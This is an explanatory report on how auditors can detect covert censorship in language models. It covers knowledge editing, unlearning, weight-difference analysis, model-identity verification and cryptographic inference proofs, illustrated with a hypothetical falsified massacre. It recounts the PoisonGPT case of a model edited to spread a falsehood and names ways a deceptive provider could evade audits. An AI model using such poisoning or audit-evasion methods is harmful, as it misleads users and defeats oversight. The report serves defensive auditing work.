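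The classifier has to learn from examples of both versions, which an outsider seldom has for a suspect model. Training it on a different model may not work. Wizwand's *RMU-unlearning detection Qwen2.5-14B (test)* shows accuracy on Qwen2.5-14B ranging from 49.0% to 99.5%, depending on which model supplied the training examples. The choice of questions matters too. On Llama, a classifier trained only on questions about the unlearned subject was close to guessing when given answers to unrelated questions.

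Even a good classifier would raise many false alarms if unlearned models are rare. Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 models, of which 10 have undergone unlearning, with a classifier that is right about 90% of the unlearned models and 90% of the others. It would correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag 99. Some of the 9 might have unlearned pathogen biology for safety rather than political reasons. The tests covered only two unlearning methods and only hazardous knowledge, so they don't show whether a classifier would detect knowledge editing or the removal of a single historical episode.

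To find out what a model has unlearned, an auditor again needs a list of candidates. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, 2025) reports tests on 258 models treated with four unlearning methods. The tests could determine with up to 99% accuracy whether a given example had been in the forget set. An auditor would have to suspect that a model had unlearned Kessary before using such a test to confirm it.

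### When elicitation stops working

Elicitation works less well when less of the knowledge remains in the weights. An unusual prompt was often enough to recover knowledge from the censored Qwen and DeepSeek models, but unlearned models tend to need more invasive techniques. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes tests on versions of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 that had unlearned hazardous biology. The tester found the direction in which unlearning had shifted the model's internal activity and cancelled the shift. This restored 57% of the lost accuracy after RMU but only 19% after IDK-AP. It restored 64% after NPO, but that score is difficult to interpret because the model wrote incoherent text. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* confirms that a little further training can also bring back unlearned knowledge, but users of a closed chatbot can't train the model or cancel a shift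 in its internal activity.

An editor can also remove the stored knowledge itself. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, 2025) examines vectors in the weights that hold information about particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly kept the model from using them. Deleting the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the model less susceptible to adversarial prompts. There is even less for elicitation to find in models whose developers filter a subject out of the training data.

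A successful elicitation is therefore far more informative than a failed one. If a model that denied knowing about Kessary later names the union leader and the date, and the auditor didn't supply them, the facts were in its weights. If every technique fails, the model may never have learned about the shooting, someone may have removed that knowledge, or the techniques may be too weak. The auditor can narrow this down by training a similar model to withhold a known fact and checking whether the same techniques recover it. If they do, suppression becomes less likely for Kessary, but the answers still can't show whether the knowledge was completely removed or never learned.

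## Finding edits in a model's weights and internal activity

Changing a model's weights can leave traces in the weights and in the model's internal activity, sometimes even when its answers sound normal. An inspector with white-box access can look for these traces, but how much they can find depends on what they already have. Some methods need a list of suspect facts, others need a checkpoint from before the change, and a few need only the edited weights.

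### Starting from a list of suspect facts

If a model wrongly states that Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Prize for literature, the error could come from a bad web page in the training data or from a later edit to the model. In *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), Youssef, Zhao and colleagues trained classifiers to tell edited facts from facts learned in pre-training. They made 1,000 edits with each of four methods to GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and kept those that also changed the answer to a reworded question. For each fact, the classifier received the numbers in the model's last layer just before the answer and the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. They trained it on only 63 edited facts and 63 unedited ones.

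The probabilities a model assigns to its answers help reveal edits because editing methods sharply raise the probability of the new answer. An edited model often gives the false answer a higher probability than it gives facts it learned from text. The editing method MEND also raises the probabilities of unedited facts, which makes its edits harder to detect.

The table gives the range of F1 scores, in percent, for each method. F1 combines the share of edited facts the classifier catches with the share of flagged facts that are edits. Guessing would score about 50, because half the test facts were edits. For the last column, the researchers trained the classifier on one collection of facts and tested it on another, in a version of the model with additional training. MALMEN is a method related to MEND, and it makes many edits at once.

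| Editing method | Familiar collection of facts | Unfamiliar collection |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 91–98 | 83–91 |
| MEMIT | 74–89 | 70–77 |
| MEND | 54–81 | not tested |
| MALMEN | 62–76 | 7–64 |

Changing only the model did little to worsen the classifier's performance. Changing the collection of facts made it nearly useless for MALMEN in one direction, apparently because that method leaves different traces in the two collections. In every test, the classifier had trained on edits made with the method it had to detect, but an inspector may not know which method a censor used.

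Even a much better classifier would produce mostly false alarms, because hardly any of a model's facts are edits. Suppose somebody has edited 10 of the 10,000 facts that an inspector checks, and the classifier catches 95% of edits and wrongly flags 5% of other facts. It flags

0.95 × 10 = 9.5 edited facts and 0.05 × 9,990 = 499.5 unedited ones,

so only 9.5 of 509 flagged facts, or about 2%, are edits. The result is still useful, since people can check 509 answers against an encyclopedia but would struggle with 10,000. If the model gets a fifth of ordinary questions wrong, about 100 of the false alarms will also be factual errors, and the edits will be among roughly 110 wrong answers. A shorter list helps too. If all ten edits are among 500 politically sensitive subjects, the classifier flags about 34 of these, and 28% of the flags are right.

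The number of flags doesn't show that anyone has edited the model, since the same classifier would flag about 500 facts in an unedited one. Real classifiers may do worse. In *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2024) put insults, biased statements, misinformation and dangerous advice into four models, along with ordinary factual updates, and trained eight classifiers to separate the harmful edits from the harmless ones. The average F1 score was 0.745, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the question, the answer and the token probabilities did about as well as those that read the model's internal activity, which is encouraging for auditors who have only an API that supplies probabilities.

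Unedited facts were the hardest to classify. When Li and colleagues trained their two best classifiers on one editing method and tested them on another, the scores for unedited facts averaged 0.34 and 0.56. The classifiers also made far more errors on unedited models.

These classifiers may not mainly detect editing. One editing method hardly worked on GPT2-XL, which gave the intended answer in 1.4% of cases both before and after the edits. The best classifier still scored 0.81 on that model. Li and colleagues conclude that even failed edits leave traces. But the categories also contained different kinds of question, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise offensive questions.

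This matters for censorship because a censor's edit can look harmless. A false statement that 43 dockworkers died in a warehouse fire at Kessary reads like an ordinary factual update, and these tests give no evidence that a classifier could tell it is false.

### Finding the question a model has unlearned

Unlearning may leave no false answer to examine. Chen and colleagues could often tell from a model's internal activity that it had undergone unlearning, but an auditor also wants to know which subject the developer removed. Deepak addressed that question by testing 258 unlearned models, identifying forgotten examples with up to 99% accuracy. *FUMA*, a preprint of the same study by Mou, Deepak and colleagues, explains how the tests worked.

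The researchers usually had a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights unlearn a single question and its answer. The questions concerned either TOFU's invented authors or real public figures. An inspector then received the model and a list of questions, only one of which it had unlearned. For each question, the inspector calculated the gradient, which shows how strongly further training on that question would change each weight. Unlearning pushes the model away from one answer while keeping its answers to related questions the same. As a result, a small change to the weights makes a large difference to how the model responds to the forgotten question.

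With five questions on the list, random guessing finds the right one 20% of the time. Showing the model's answers to GPT-4 raised this only to about 23%, as did the best method based on the probability the model assigned to each text. Choosing the question with the largest gradient found the right one 41% of the time.

The researchers had unlearned each question by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights attached to the original ones. Identifying the question in 99% of cases required comparing the gradient in the adapter with the gradient in the rest of the model. This comparison still identified the question in 98% of cases when the list contained 1,000 questions. It also worked without a short list. For 30 models that had unlearned something about a public figure, the inspector first ranked the figures' names and then ranked all the questions about the top three. The right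 question, out of 2,878, came first in 90% of cases.

Mou and colleagues treat this as a threat to privacy. If a man asks a developer to remove an old conviction from its model, someone who identifies the removed question learns that there was something to hide. They add that the method can expose the internal policies of a model's creators, which is what an auditor wants to learn. An auditor who suspects censorship of the Kessary shooting already knows about it from newspapers but lacks evidence that the developer singled it out. The gradient could provide some, even if no prompt recovers the facts.

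The evidence would be weaker than the 99% figure implies. The test is based on the assumption that the model has unlearned one of the listed questions, so some question will come first even if the model has unlearned nothing. A developer can also merge the adapter into the ordinary weights before publishing the model, which would leave the inspector with nothing to compare and only the 41% method to use. The training was also unusually heavy, with 600 passes over a single example. The study covers four unlearning methods, but the preprint reports results for only one, a form of gradient ascent with a retain loss.

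### Comparing two checkpoints

If the inspector has a checkpoint from before any change, they can subtract the old weights from the new ones. Li and colleagues point out that this makes it trivial to see whether anyone has changed the model. The difference can also show a good deal about the change.

In the earlier two-by-two example of a ROME edit, the matrix [[2, 0], [0, 1]] became [[0, 0], [3, 1]]. The difference is

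[[−2, 0], [3, 0]].

Both rows are multiples of (1, 0), the key of the edited subject, and the column (−2, 3) is the change in its value. In a real model, the difference would be zero everywhere except in one matrix, where every row would again be a multiple of a single row, the subject's key with the correction C⁻¹ applied. The inspector can estimate C from ordinary text, undo the correction and run a list of names through the model to see whose key points in the same direction. In principle, the inspector could identify Liu Xiaobo this way without asking the model about prizes.

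Other methods should leave different patterns, judging by their formulas. MEMIT changes several layers. In each one, the difference between the original and edited weights can't have more linearly independent rows than there are edited facts, so counting those rows gives a minimum number of edited facts. RMU changes only three neighbouring layers.

These patterns are easy to see only if nothing else happened between the two checkpoints. Developers usually publish a new version after much more training, which changes nearly every weight, so an edit would be a small part of the total change. The inspector then has to compare how the two versions behave. Mou and colleagues tried this by measuring how far each candidate question's probability had fallen between the original model and the unlearned one. They picked the right question out of five in 49% of cases, compared with 20% when they looked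 at the unlearned model alone.

*Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) describes a similar attack that infers whether a particular text was in the forget set using only queries to both versions. With access to the weights, an attacker could also reconstruct unlearned texts. Withdrawing the old version would prevent these attacks on a closed model, but people who have downloaded an open-weight model keep their copies. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* therefore gives open-weight models as a case in which an attacker has the outputs of both versions, and an auditor has them too.

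All these comparisons of behaviour need candidate questions or texts, unless the inspector reconstructs the texts from the weights. Comparing the models' internal activity may reveal the subject of an edit without any. When Slocum and colleagues amplified the average difference in activity between a model trained on false documents and the original, the trained model answered unrelated prompts with text resembling those documents. If a suspect model treated this way answered a request for a cake recipe with text about warehouse fires in a port, an inspector would know what to investigate. But each of those models had been trained on only one false claim. The difference between two public releases would also reflect everything else the newer model had learned, so Kessary might not stand out.

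### Working from the edited weights alone

Most people who download a model don't have the checkpoint from before a suspected edit. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, by Youssef and colleagues, examines what an inspector can learn without that checkpoint and without knowing which fact was edited.

Their methods work because a ROME edit differs from the changes ordinary training makes. Training builds a matrix through many small adjustments in many directions, whereas ROME adds one large adjustment in a single direction, strong enough to outweigh the other ways the model would retrieve the old answer. In GPT2-XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of the rows of this adjustment point the same way, which makes the rows of the edited matrix more similar to each other. For one kind of fact in GPT2-XL, their average similarity rose to more than 175 times its earlier value. An inspector could spot such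 a matrix by comparing it with those in the model's other layers. In Llama 3, about half the adjustment's rows point one way and half the other, and the similarity doesn't noticeably rise.

#### Inferring the new answer

Youssef and colleagues trained one layer of the model to extract the new answer from an edited matrix. They used 600 matrices from practice edits whose answers they knew. They inserted these one at a time, always with the same five meaningless tokens as input, and trained the layer to output the new answer while leaving the edited matrix unchanged. They then inserted matrices from edits not used in training and checked whether the model produced the right answer.

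With ROME, this worked in 91% to 99% of cases across four models. It worked almost as well for kinds of fact absent from the practice edits.

| Model | New answer inferred, familiar kinds of fact | New answer inferred, new kinds of fact | Original answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 99.7% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 87.5% | 62.9% |

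The method recovers the answer "literature" but not the name Liu Xiaobo. A separate classifier could narrow the search by predicting what kind of fact the edit concerned. Choosing among 30 kinds, it was right 65% of the time for GPT2-XL and 27% for Llama 3, compared with about 4% for random guessing. The inspector would still have to find the person by asking the model questions.

The practice edits started from the same unedited model as the edits under test. An inspector who has that model can find edits by subtracting its weights from the suspect model's, without training anything. An inspector without it would have to practise on the suspect model or a closely related one, and Youssef and colleagues did not test how well that works.

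#### Restoring the old answer

The method for reversing edits needs no practice edits. It uses a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to write the edited matrix W′ as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each u is a column of numbers and each v is a row, all scaled to length 1. The singular value σ measures the component's strength, and the components are ordered from strongest to weakest. If the edit is among the strongest components, dropping the first few should remove it.

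A small example shows why dropping a matrix's strongest component can remove an edit, and why it can fail. The original matrix is [[1, 0, 0], [0, 2, 0], [0, 0, 1]], whose components have strengths 2, 1 and 1. An edit adds 9 to the first entry, so the strengths become 10, 2 and 1. Dropping the strongest component leaves [[0, 0, 0], [0, 2, 0], [0, 0, 1]], which removes the edit but also the original 1 in that entry. If the edit had added only 0.5, the strongest component would still be the 2, and dropping it would have destroyed original knowledge and kept the edit.

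For ROME edits, dropping 10 to 15 components gave the best results, which appear in the last column of the table. The researchers counted an original answer as restored if the model's next token matched the unedited model's. In GPT2-XL, the strongest component was almost identical to the edit, but in Llama 3 the edit was spread over several strong components, and dropping only the first restored 5% of the original answers. In all four models, the new answer disappeared more often than the old one returned, but in Qwen the new answer survived in about a quarter of cases. For example, after an edit that credited Nissan with the BMW 5 Series, the repaired Qwen model still named Nissan. Dropping 15 components did not visibly lower Llama 3's scores on six general tests.

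Dropping components can also help show whether anyone has edited a matrix. Youssef and colleagues had models continue each of 100 Wikipedia passages several times, with between 0 and 15 components dropped, and counted the different continuations of each passage. The average for GPT-J was 1.37 with the original matrix and 2.46 with an edited one. For Llama 3 the gap was smaller, 1.36 against 1.84. An inspector needs only the suspect model for this test, but has to decide how many different continuations are suspicious.

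Most of this fails against AlphaEdit, which keeps an edit away from the directions that existing knowledge uses, so the new answer is less dominant. Inferring the new answer worked in only 2% to 3% of cases. Restoring the original worked in 81% of cases for GPT2-XL and 64% for Llama 3, but the researchers had to drop 475 and 2,162 components respectively. They found how many to drop by checking against the original model's answers, which an inspector without that model can't do. With other editing methods, the new answer was readable in over 99% of MEND edits, 91% of MEMIT edits to Qwen, and 66% of MEMIT edits to Mistral, a model of similar size.

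### Reversing some edits and keeping others

An edited model may contain useful updates as well as a censor's changes, and dropping the strongest components removes both. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to reverse only chosen edits. The method needs the edited weights and a list of facts the inspector already knows were edited.

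They multiply every number in a strong component's u and v by a separate gate between 0 and 1, instead of dropping the component entirely. They train the gates so that, on the listed facts, the model behaves like a version with all the strong components removed. A penalty discourages changes to how the model processes words other than the subject's name. Finally, they rescale each u and v to its original length, which turned out to protect the edits they wanted to keep.

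They tested this on models with 100 edits by reversing 50 at once. For ROME edits on one standard collection of facts, the repaired GPT2-XL agreed with the original model on 96% of the reversed facts and kept its edited answer on 74% of the others. For Llama 3, the figures were 76% and 84%. Dropping the strong components entirely would have left only 21% of the other answers unchanged on GPT2-XL and 31% on Llama 3. AlphaEdit edits were again harder to reverse selectively, with figures of 50% and 57% on Llama 3. Reversing one fact at a time usually worked better.

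Jiang and colleagues also tested a simpler approach, using AlphaEdit to edit the 50 facts back to their estimated original answers. On the same collection of facts, this generally preserved more of the remaining edits than the gates did. On a second collection, where several facts often concerned the same subject, the gates usually preserved more.

The method appeals to auditors because the repaired model may give the answer the original would have given. A developer could also use it to remove a redistributor's false account of Kessary while keeping an update about a new prime minister. But both would first need a reliable list of the edited facts. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how mistakes in the list affect the result. At the false-alarm rate used in the earlier calculation, about 98% of the facts on a classifier's list would be unedited.

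### Changes that leave little to find

The models in these tests had at most 13 billion weights and were inspected soon after the change, with no further training in between. *Has this Fact been Edited?* included models with additional training, but they were edited after that training. A redistributor might edit a model and then train it on customer-service conversations for a month. Backdoors planted by editing have survived further training, so a false fact might too, but these tests don't show whether its trace in the weights would survive.

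The tests also concentrate on methods that change one fact at a time. Training on thousands of synthetic documents is far better at rewriting an episode, and it makes small changes to many weights, as ordinary training does, so there is no single strong component to drop. *Has this Fact been Edited?* leaves detecting edits made by fine-tuning to future work. A censor who expects an inspection could also choose a method that leaves weaker traces.

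If a developer removes every document about the Kessary shooting before pre-training, there is no edit to find, no earlier checkpoint that contains the fact and no old answer to restore. Evidence of the removal could only come from sources outside the weights, such as the training data, the filtering software or the people who ran it.

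## Proving which model is running and how it was made

A publisher's name is weak evidence of what is in a model's weights. *PoisonGPT* describes how Huynh and Hardouin, of the company Mithril Security, showed this in 2023. They used ROME to make GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man to land on the moon. They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", without the h. According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was only for research, but it did not mention the false claim about Gagarin.

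The edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark was within 0.1% of the original's. This small difference is unsurprising, because ToxiGen tests how models handle hateful language, which an edit about the moon landing would hardly affect. But a school that downloaded the model for history lessons would probably not have run a better test.

Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under EleutherAI's name, so Huynh and Hardouin used a misspelling of it. The site disabled their model after they announced what they had done. Hugging Face does not check how a model was made. Youssef and colleagues point out that altered models can circulate under names close to the original.

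Verifying a model involves three separate questions: whether a file is the one the developer released, whether the model behind a chatbot is the one its operator names, and whether the model was made using only the declared steps. Suppose a developer publishes checkpoint A, which gives the correct answer that soldiers shot the dockworkers at Kessary. The developer then edits only that answer, so that the model attributes the deaths to a fire, and runs its chatbot on the edited checkpoint B. An honest developer announces that B has replaced A and that the answer about Kessary has changed. A careless one leaves "A" in its documentation. A deceptive one claims that it still runs A, or presents B as a routine update.

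### Hashes and signatures

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and finding a second file with the same string should be infeasible. If the developer publishes A's hash, anyone who downloads A can compute the hash of their copy and compare the two. They have to get the published hash from somewhere other than the download page, because an attacker who can replace the file there can also replace the hash.

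A digital signature also shows who issued the file. The developer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. Users still have to know whose key to expect, because Huynh and Hardouin could have signed their model as "EleuterAI" with a valid signature.

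A signature on B proves who issued B and that nobody has altered it since, but it is no evidence of what the developer removed or rewrote before signing. The honest, careless and deceptive developers can all sign B, and an insider can get B signed by changing the weights just before the company's software signs them. However, the deceptive developer can't pass B off as A to someone who has A's hash. Comparing hashes would also expose the careless developer's mistake if it uploaded B under A's name.

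Converting a model's weights to 8-bit numbers changes the hash, so a harmless compressed copy fails the comparison just as an edited one does. Whoever converts the model has to sign the new file and name the original, and an outsider can confirm that one came from the other only by repeating the conversion. A developer could also sign two different files as "B" and give auditors the harmless one. Recording every signed release in a public log that nobody can rewrite would make the second file visible.

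### Comparing answers with a reference

A chatbot's users can't hash its weights, so they have to work from its answers. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin gave the same prompts to commercial services and to the published weights, and tested whether the two sets of answers differed by more than chance. In summer 2024, they found that 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that didn't match those from Meta's weights. Each test cost less than a dollar. A provider may have compressed the weights to save money, so such a difference is not evidence of censorship.

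Later tests are cheap enough to run every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent services the single letter "x" and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so they compared averages from two periods:

S = (1/n) · Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later period, and n is the number of tokens. A large S suggests something has changed. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning and costs about 14 cents a year per service. Over four months it flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 services. Two companies replied to questions about earlier suspected changes but declined to give details.

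Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found that only 23% of the services they checked return log probabilities. They therefore look for prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely reply. The model switches between the two even when the randomness in its choice of words is set to zero, but a tiny change to the weights can make it choose the same one every time. They monitored 53 services this way for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight.

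Both methods would probably catch a careless developer who replaced A with a newly trained model, but they are much less certain to catch B. The researchers tested fine-tuning, random noise and the removal of weights, but not knowledge editing. Since a ROME edit mainly affects related subjects, B may respond to "x" almost exactly as A does.

Honest services also vary, which makes small differences even harder to interpret. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, after allowing for settings that providers rarely document, such as a default system prompt. The paper tests this method on services that secretly sent 10% of requests to another model. With 200 requests, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test setups. Two earlier methods that had to make the same allowances detected nothing in the setups where the paper compares them.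 But in one setup *API-TAIL* never detected switching to the previous release of the same model, and A and B are far more alike than two releases are.

A deceptive developer can also treat testers differently. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send them to the model it claims to serve. Our developer could more simply run both checkpoints and send only questions about Kessary to B, in which case every test that doesn't mention Kessary would compare A with A.

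### Attestation by the hardware

Some chips can provide evidence of what they are running. The chip computes hashes of the software it loads and signs them with a secret key installed at the factory. A user can check the signature against the manufacturer's records. If that software loads only weights with a specific hash, the signed hashes also identify the checkpoint.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) discusses such hardware as a way to prove which model a service runs. The chip computes answers as usual, so attestation is fast and the model's size is not the main obstacle. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) notes that users must trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of its protected area.

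Attestation is available for Nvidia's H100, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia's stated protection excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This exclusion is a problem for detecting covert censorship because a developer that runs its own data centre has unlimited physical access to the chips.

Attestation would expose the careless developer, because the hash in the attestation report would not match the documentation. It would also stop the deceptive developer from claiming to run A, provided that each answer could be shown to come from the attested machine and not from another one. That developer could still truthfully attest to running B and call B a routine update.

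### Cryptographic proofs of an answer

A cryptographic proof of inference shows that particular weights produced a particular answer, without requiring trust in a chip's manufacturer. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. The model then has to compute its answer in exact whole-number arithmetic, and the developer's software generates a proof that every step follows from the prompt and the committed weights. The user can check the proof without repeating the computation. A company with a closed model needs a zero-knowledge proof, which also hides the weights.

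These proofs recently became much faster to produce. In 2025 *DiFR* cited an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take 18 days, with a separate proof for each token. The table shows how many tokens per second several systems can process, calculated from figures reported by Xia and colleagues and in Solberg's *Sable* (2026). The systems differ in hardware and in what they prove, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

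| System | Model | Tokens per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 2.6 | One A100 |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 44 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 | One H100 |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | 111 | One H100 |

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the company's FlashProve system as a way for users to check that nobody has secretly substituted another model. By default, a proof covers only one token of the answer. An optional setting covers every token, but by a looser standard. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its weights for any one token, so proving its output takes less computation than its size suggests.

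Proving an answer still takes far longer than producing it. Solberg reports that Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it proves and costs about 6 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. A developer could store its answers and prove only those that an auditor selects. If the developer has committed to A, it can't produce a valid proof for B's answer about a fire, so one saved answer about Kessary would be enough to catch it.

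However, the service has to run the whole-number version of the model that the proof describes, or honest answers could fail the check too. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5 chooses the same next token as the original at only 86% of positions, although its versions of two newer models score almost as well as the originals on general tests.

Methods that need less computation check only part of the model's work. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the model's internal activity and then reveals a few randomly chosen values, which takes milliseconds. The guarantee covers only substitutes that behave very differently from the declared model, so it does not cover B, which behaves like A on almost every question. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) checks a sample of layers and has handled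 a model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers. In that model, a check of eight random layers would miss an edit confined to one layer nine times out of ten, so an auditor would have to repeat the check on many answers about Kessary.

A more basic limit is that even a complete proof ties an answer only to the weights the developer committed to, not to any outside reference. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) stresses this point and shows that a company could commit to a large model in which many layers do nothing, and every proof would still be valid. Likewise, a developer that commits to B from the start can produce a valid proof for every answer about the fire.

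If A is public, an outsider can compute Sable's commitment from it and see that the developer committed to something else. But Sable does not hide the weights well enough for closed models. FlashProve does hide them, but its users learn only that the same unknown model keeps answering.

### Records of how the weights came about

To show that only declared steps produced a model, a developer needs a record that it can't rewrite later. During training, it can regularly save a checkpoint and publish hashes of the checkpoint, the data used since the previous one, and the training software. The hashes commit the developer to the contents without revealing them. An auditor can later pick a segment of the training, obtain its starting checkpoint, data and software, rerun it, and compare the result with the next recorded checkpoint. Proof-of-learning relies on this kind of replay, which Xia and colleagues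 describe as requiring little computation but providing only statistical evidence.

One weakness is that replays rarely match exactly, because chips round numbers and order their calculations slightly differently. The auditor therefore has to accept a segment if

‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ δ,

where θ is the recorded checkpoint, θ′ is the auditor's own result and δ is a small tolerance. Each replay starts from a recorded checkpoint, so the deviations don't add up in the test. Suppose an edit moves the weights a distance of 1 and δ is 0.01. In principle, the developer could spread the edit over a little more than 100 segments, and every one of them would pass. Software that makes the calculations exactly repeatable would remove the need for a tolerance, and such software already exists for checking answers.

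The auditor also doesn't have the resources to replay everything. If one of a record's 10,000 segments is false and the auditor replays 100 at random, the chance of finding the false one is 1%. Starting with the segments where the weights changed most would help catch an edit made in one jump, since ordinary training is unlikely to reproduce it.

If an honest developer publishes A, the edit and the editing software, an auditor can easily check the edit by applying it to A and confirming that the result is B. A careless developer may have no usable record, perhaps because it overwrote the data. A deceptive one might supply a flawless record that ends with A, leaving out the edit. The auditor would notice that B's hash is missing from that record only after learning from attestation or a proof that B is the model in use.

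The developer could also make the change within the recorded training, by training A on thousands of synthetic documents about the fire. A replay would then confirm that the recorded data produced B, but somebody would have to search millions of other texts to find the false reports. If the developer instead removed all mention of Kessary before the record began, every segment would replay perfectly without revealing the removal. A useful record therefore has to start with the data as the developer collected it and include the software that filtered it.

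Cryptographic proofs can replace the replay and keep the data private, but they are still too slow for pre-training. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving 1,000 steps at four minutes each would take almost three days.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this by proving how well a finished checkpoint predicts texts that an auditor chooses, however long the training took. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main part of such a proof takes about two minutes for a 512-token text. The proof does not establish the checkpoint's history, but an auditor could use it to check whether a closed model predicts newspaper reports of the Kessary shooting much less accurately than reports of similar shootings.

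### Keeping old versions

All these checks are much more informative if somebody still has A, because an auditor can then compare its weights with B's. If A was a closed model, the developer may have the only copy.

Storage is a weak reason to delete the unedited model, A. At two bytes per weight, even Llama 4 Maverick takes up only about 800 gigabytes. A developer that doesn't want to publish A could deposit a copy with an independent archive, or keep it and publish its hash. An auditor who asks for A years later could then use the hash to check that the developer hasn't supplied a version with the same edit as the edited model, B.

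Once a service retires A, outsiders can no longer query it. Gao and colleagues suggest using samples that an auditor collected earlier as the reference, which works for detecting general changes. It would reveal the Kessary edit only if someone had asked A about Kessary before it was retired. An archive of answers to thousands of questions about disputed events would improve the odds of detection. Publishing a dated hash of the archive would help the archivist show that no answers were invented later.

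A model's retirement can also be easy to miss. In January 2026 the provider Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to another with about twice as many weights, so a program that requested the old model by name would have received answers from the new one. Together AI noted this in its public list of changes, which allowed Chauvin and colleagues to explain one of the eight changes they had detected.

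### Prompts, filters and search

A service can run exactly the declared weights and still give a censored answer. When xAI changed Grok's system prompt in 2025, a hash or proof of the weights would have remained valid. A proof of inference does cover the full text the model received, including any system prompt, but the operator may not want users to read that text. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents a prototype meant to prove which hidden prompt a service used without revealing it. The prototype took 450 seconds to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

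Filters need separate evidence because they act before or after the model. Solberg notes that FlashProve accepts a truncated answer as valid, so an output filter could remove the last paragraph about Kessary without invalidating the proof. Sable also proves that the model stopped where its rules require. Neither proof would help if an input filter blocked the user's question, because there would be no answer to prove.

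An operator could publish a dated hash for every version of its system prompt, filtering software and lists of blocked terms, and give auditors the contents. For search, it would have to record the query, the results and the pages it passed to the model. An auditor could then reconstruct why the chatbot described a fire on a particular day, even if the weights were those of A. To find out whether the search engine had left out newspaper reports of the shooting, the auditor would also have to run the query on another search engine.

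## What developers disclose and what auditors can see

Outsiders can use an archived checkpoint to show that a model's account of the Kessary shooting changed between two versions, but not to learn who wanted the change or why. For that, they need either an honest public record from the developer or an auditor who has seen the company's files.

### A record of changes

A useful record would list every deliberate change to what a model says about a chosen subject, including changes to the training data, system prompt and filters. The table shows an honest entry for Kessary beside the closest information that leading developers usually publish.

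| Field | Example entry | Nearest thing developers publish |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 3 February 2026 | Release dates of new versions |
| Method | Further training on 12,000 synthetic documents | A general account of the model's training |
| Subject | How the Kessary dockworkers died | Broad categories, such as weapons |
| Reason | Complaint that the shooting is a rumour | General principles of behaviour |
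| Requested by | The interior ministry | Counts of government requests for user data |
| Tests | 97 of 100 answers mentioned gunfire before the change and 2 of 100 afterwards, with no change for 50 other strikes | Scores on general benchmarks |

Knowing who requested a change helps most in telling censorship from correction, but a censor has the most reason to leave that name out. The tests matter because a vague phrase like "improved accuracy on historical topics" could describe the Kessary edit as well as a real repair. Anyone with the earlier version of the model could repeat the tests. Barez and colleagues point out that privacy law treats deletion as something that either happened or didn't, while existing tests can only show that it is more or less probable. An entry should therefore report the test results, not just that the developer deleted something.

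Developers already publish several kinds of document that overlap with such a record. A system card, the report that accompanies a new model, usually covers dangerous abilities at length. Some cards also include tests of political even-handedness, which compare the model's answers to matching requests from the left and the right. Such a test could reveal a tilt towards one party, but not that the model lacks knowledge of a massacre neither party talks about.

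Behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, describe how a company wants its model to act, and critics can hold the company to them. But a general commitment to truthfulness is not evidence that the company has made no exceptions.

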